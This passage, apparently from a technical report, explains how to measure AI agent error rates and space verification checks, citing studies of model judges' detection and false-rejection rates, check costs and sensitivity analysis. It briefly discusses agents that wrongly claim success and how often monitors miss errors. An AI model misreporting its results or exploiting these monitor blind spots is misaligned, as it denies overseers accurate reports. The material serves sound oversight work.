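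Without a person to confirm the reported errors, estimating the error rate takes at least three judges, even if the judges are independent. Two judges' verdicts can combine in four ways, which gives three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns: the error rate, and a d and an f for each judge. Three judges give seven frequencies for seven unknowns, and Ameur and colleagues show that this is enough if the judges' mistakes are independent and each judge is better than chance. Real judges' mistakes are often not independent, as with the blind spots described earlier. In the paper's simulation, increasing the dependence between judges raised the average error of the three-judge estimate from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. Having people audit a random 10% of runs kept the average error below one percentage point.

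### How well model judges detect errors

Rahman and colleagues tested six models as judges of complete runs, including 600 software engineering runs and 721 computer-use runs. The table shows how many of the flawed runs each judge caught. The share of correct runs each judge rejected is calculated from the published precision and recall and the numbers of flawed and correct runs.

| Judge | Software: flawed runs caught (d) | Software: right runs rejected (f) | Computer use: flawed runs caught (d) | Computer use: right runs rejected (f) |
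|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 98% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 97% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 34% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 92% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 39% | 92% | 72% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 74% | 55% | 84% | 62% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges detect failure much more reliably in computer use than in software engineering. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88% for computer use, but a judge that rejected every run would score 86%, because three quarters of the runs were flawed. In software engineering, rejecting every run would score 68%, and only GPT-5.5 did better, at 70%. The difference between d and f is more informative, ranging from 15 to 28 percentage points for software engineering and from 18 to 41 for computer use.

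If a segment check had GPT-5.5's software rates, it would reject 55% of correct segments, and these false rejections alone would multiply the work by 1/(1 − 0.55) ≈ 2.2. After ten unchecked steps in the standard case, a pass would lower the probability of an error from 18% to 8%, or only to 16% with Claude Opus 4.6's rates.

The runs in the table averaged about 30 steps, and the judges may do better on shorter segments. On 102 scientific runs averaging ten steps, GPT-5.5 caught 79% of flawed runs and rejected 11% of correct ones, though the tasks were also of a different kind. Newer models may do better as well.

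Judges were worse at finding where the error was. They named the exact step of the first mistake in 7% to 27% of flawed software runs and 23% to 32% of flawed computer-use runs. GPT-5.5 was off by about seven steps on average in both kinds of run. An agent that used GPT-5.5 to choose where to restart would often restart in the wrong place, so returning to the last checkpoint is safer when segments are only ten steps long.

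Zhao, Li and colleagues tested something closer to an intermediate check, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the beginning of a run and judged whether the run was already beyond recovery. It caught 18.2% of unrecoverable runs when it knew only the task's name, and 28.8% when it also had the requirements. The improvement was largest where the agent had ignored a requirement, with detection rising from 3% to 22%. It raised false alarms on 2% to 3% of the early parts of successful runs.

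That f is low, but so is d. Suppose the standard agent has a perfect check every ten steps, and we add this monitor halfway between checks, with each reading taking a tenth as much work as a step. With d = 0.29, the monitor saves work only if f is below about 1.7%. At 2% to 3%, it would slightly increase the total work.

Judges have similar trouble with agents that wrongly claim success. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Advani that tried five judges with five prompting strategies on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. No combination had an AUROC above 0.65. For yes-or-no verdicts, an AUROC of 0.65 means that d is 30 percentage points higher than f, which is close to the best software result in the table.

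The results for planted medical errors are much better. Ghafouri gave six open-weight judges 416 faulty runs and their correct originals. Judges given only the final answer rejected about 55% of the correct runs and could not distinguish them from the faulty ones. When the judges were also given the agent's actions, they still rejected 39% to 44% of the correct runs. Adding the data that the record system had returned lowered this to between 6% and 8% and raised the difference between d and f to about 75 points. Planted faults in carefully verified runs are probably easier to judge than natural ones, but the comparison between judges with more and less information is still fair. It suggests that a check should include the evidence behind an action.

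The labels collected for measurement can also train a better check. Rahman and colleagues used theirs to train Scout, a judge with four billion parameters. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents solved 90.2% of tasks, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose.

### What a check costs

To express V in steps, the planner must measure checks and steps in the same unit, usually tokens, delay or human time. The choice of unit can change V greatly.

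The planner calculates the token cost of a check by adding up the tokens the checker reads and writes, weighted by price. The 14-billion-parameter judge in the support desk wrote an average of 391 tokens per verdict. A checker's input can cost more than its output, especially if it has to reread the whole history.

Mohammadi measured a delay of 10.4 seconds per run with the same judge. A majority vote among three verdicts took 30.2 seconds, with no measurable improvement. If an agent takes five seconds per step, V ≈ 2 for the single verdict and V ≈ 6 for the vote.

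Zhou and colleagues found that people spent 32 of the 247 seconds per task confirming results and 22 seconds diagnosing errors. Diagnosis is part of recovery, so only the 32 seconds belong in V, divided among the confirmations in the task. An agent step takes 10 to 20 seconds, so 32 seconds is about two or three steps. The ratio can be much higher in money. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and an agent step costs two cents, 32 seconds of review cost as much as 27 steps. At an error rate of 2%, the best interval is then about 25 steps instead of nine.

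The planner should time checks on segments of different lengths to separate the fixed part of the checking time from the part that grows with the segment. Suppose reviewing five steps takes 30 seconds and reviewing 20 steps takes 75. Each step then adds three seconds, and the remaining 15 seconds are fixed. If an agent step takes ten seconds, the fixed part equals 1.5 steps and the rest adds 0.3 per step, so V in the interval formula is 1.5/1.3 ≈ 1.2. A planner who had timed only the 20-step review would use V = 7.5 and check every 16 steps instead of every seven, which adds about 10% to the total time.

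Zhou and colleagues estimated their times from a pilot study in which ten people checked at random points. Random points are useful here because they produce both short and long reviews.

### How much precision is enough

Cost changes little near the optimal interval, so a rough estimate of ε is usually good enough to space the checks. The table shows the effect, in the standard case, of calculating the interval from a wrong error rate. The true rate is 2% throughout, and the costs are averages for long runs, scaled to 60 steps.

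| Error rate the planner believes | Interval chosen | Cost per 60 steps | Increase in total cost | Increase in avoidable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 19 | 97 | 11% | 34% |
| 1% | 13 | 90 | 2% | 7% |
| 2% | 9 | 88 | – | – |
| 4% | 6 | 90 | 3% | 8% |
| 8% | 4 | 98 | 11% | 34% |

The simpler formula √(V/ε) gives intervals of 5, 10 and 20 steps for estimated error rates of 8%, 2% and 0.5%. If the true rate is 2%, checking every 5 steps takes about 5% more work than checking every 10, and checking every 20 takes about 12% more. The formula makes intervals slightly too long, which partly offsets the effect of overestimating ε but worsens the effect of underestimating it.

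The same pattern holds for supercomputers. In the University of Toronto technical report *Checkpoint/Restart in Practice*, El-Sayed and Schroeder simulated Young's formula on failure logs from 20 systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with about 23,600 failures. They tested the formula with failure rates that were wrong by up to a factor of five in either direction. An error of a factor of two raised the wasted time by at most 5% to 10%. These are percentages of the waste, so they correspond to the last column of the table.

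Theory predicts this result. At Young's interval, saves and repeated work waste equal amounts of time. If the planner misjudges the failure rate by a factor of x, one of these amounts grows by a factor of √x and the other shrinks by the same factor, so the total waste is (√x + 1/√x)/2 times the minimum. This is 6% above the minimum for a factor of two and 25% above it for a factor of four. Misjudging how long a save takes has the same effect, and El-Sayed and Schroeder found similar results when they tested this.

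They also estimated the failure rate while the system ran, using a moving average of recent failures. This worked about as well as knowing the true average in advance, and slightly better on two systems whose failure rates changed a lot over the years. More complicated methods that adjusted the interval to the time since the last failure brought only marginal gains.

About ten first errors are enough to estimate ε to within roughly a factor of two. At an error rate of 2%, that takes 500 labelled steps instead of 3,000. Forecasting how many runs will succeed requires the larger sample, because small differences in ε change the result considerably. If ε is 0.015, 40% of unchecked 60-step runs succeed, but if it is 0.025, only 22% do.

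Final quality also depends strongly on d. In the earlier example with a check every ten steps and f = 0.1, 35% of runs end wrong if d is 0.7. If d could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, that share could range from 43% down to 25%, while the expected work would only range from 89 to 93 steps. A planner who has promised a certain quality therefore needs many more known errors to estimate d than one who only wants to save work.

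### A measurement procedure

1. Write down what counts as a step and what counts as an error. Run the agent with the harness and checks it will use in practice.
2. Draw runs at random from each kind of task. Have two people read each run up to its first error and note whether the agent later corrected it without a check.
3. For each kind of task, divide the number of first errors by the number of steps read. About ten first errors are enough to space the checks, and about 60 give a useful forecast of success.
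4. Give the check these natural errors and a larger number of right segments, all of the length it will cover in practice. Add planted faults to get more cases, and compare its results on planted and natural errors of the same kind.
5. Measure the cost of the check for short and long segments, and separate the fixed part from the part that grows.
6. Calculate the best interval, then repeat the calculation with half and double the error rate. Collect more data only if the difference in cost matters.
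7. Test the forecast on new runs, as Zhao and colleagues did with GPT-6 Astra. Keep auditing a random sample of accepted work, and start a new count when the model, the harness or the mix of tasks changes.
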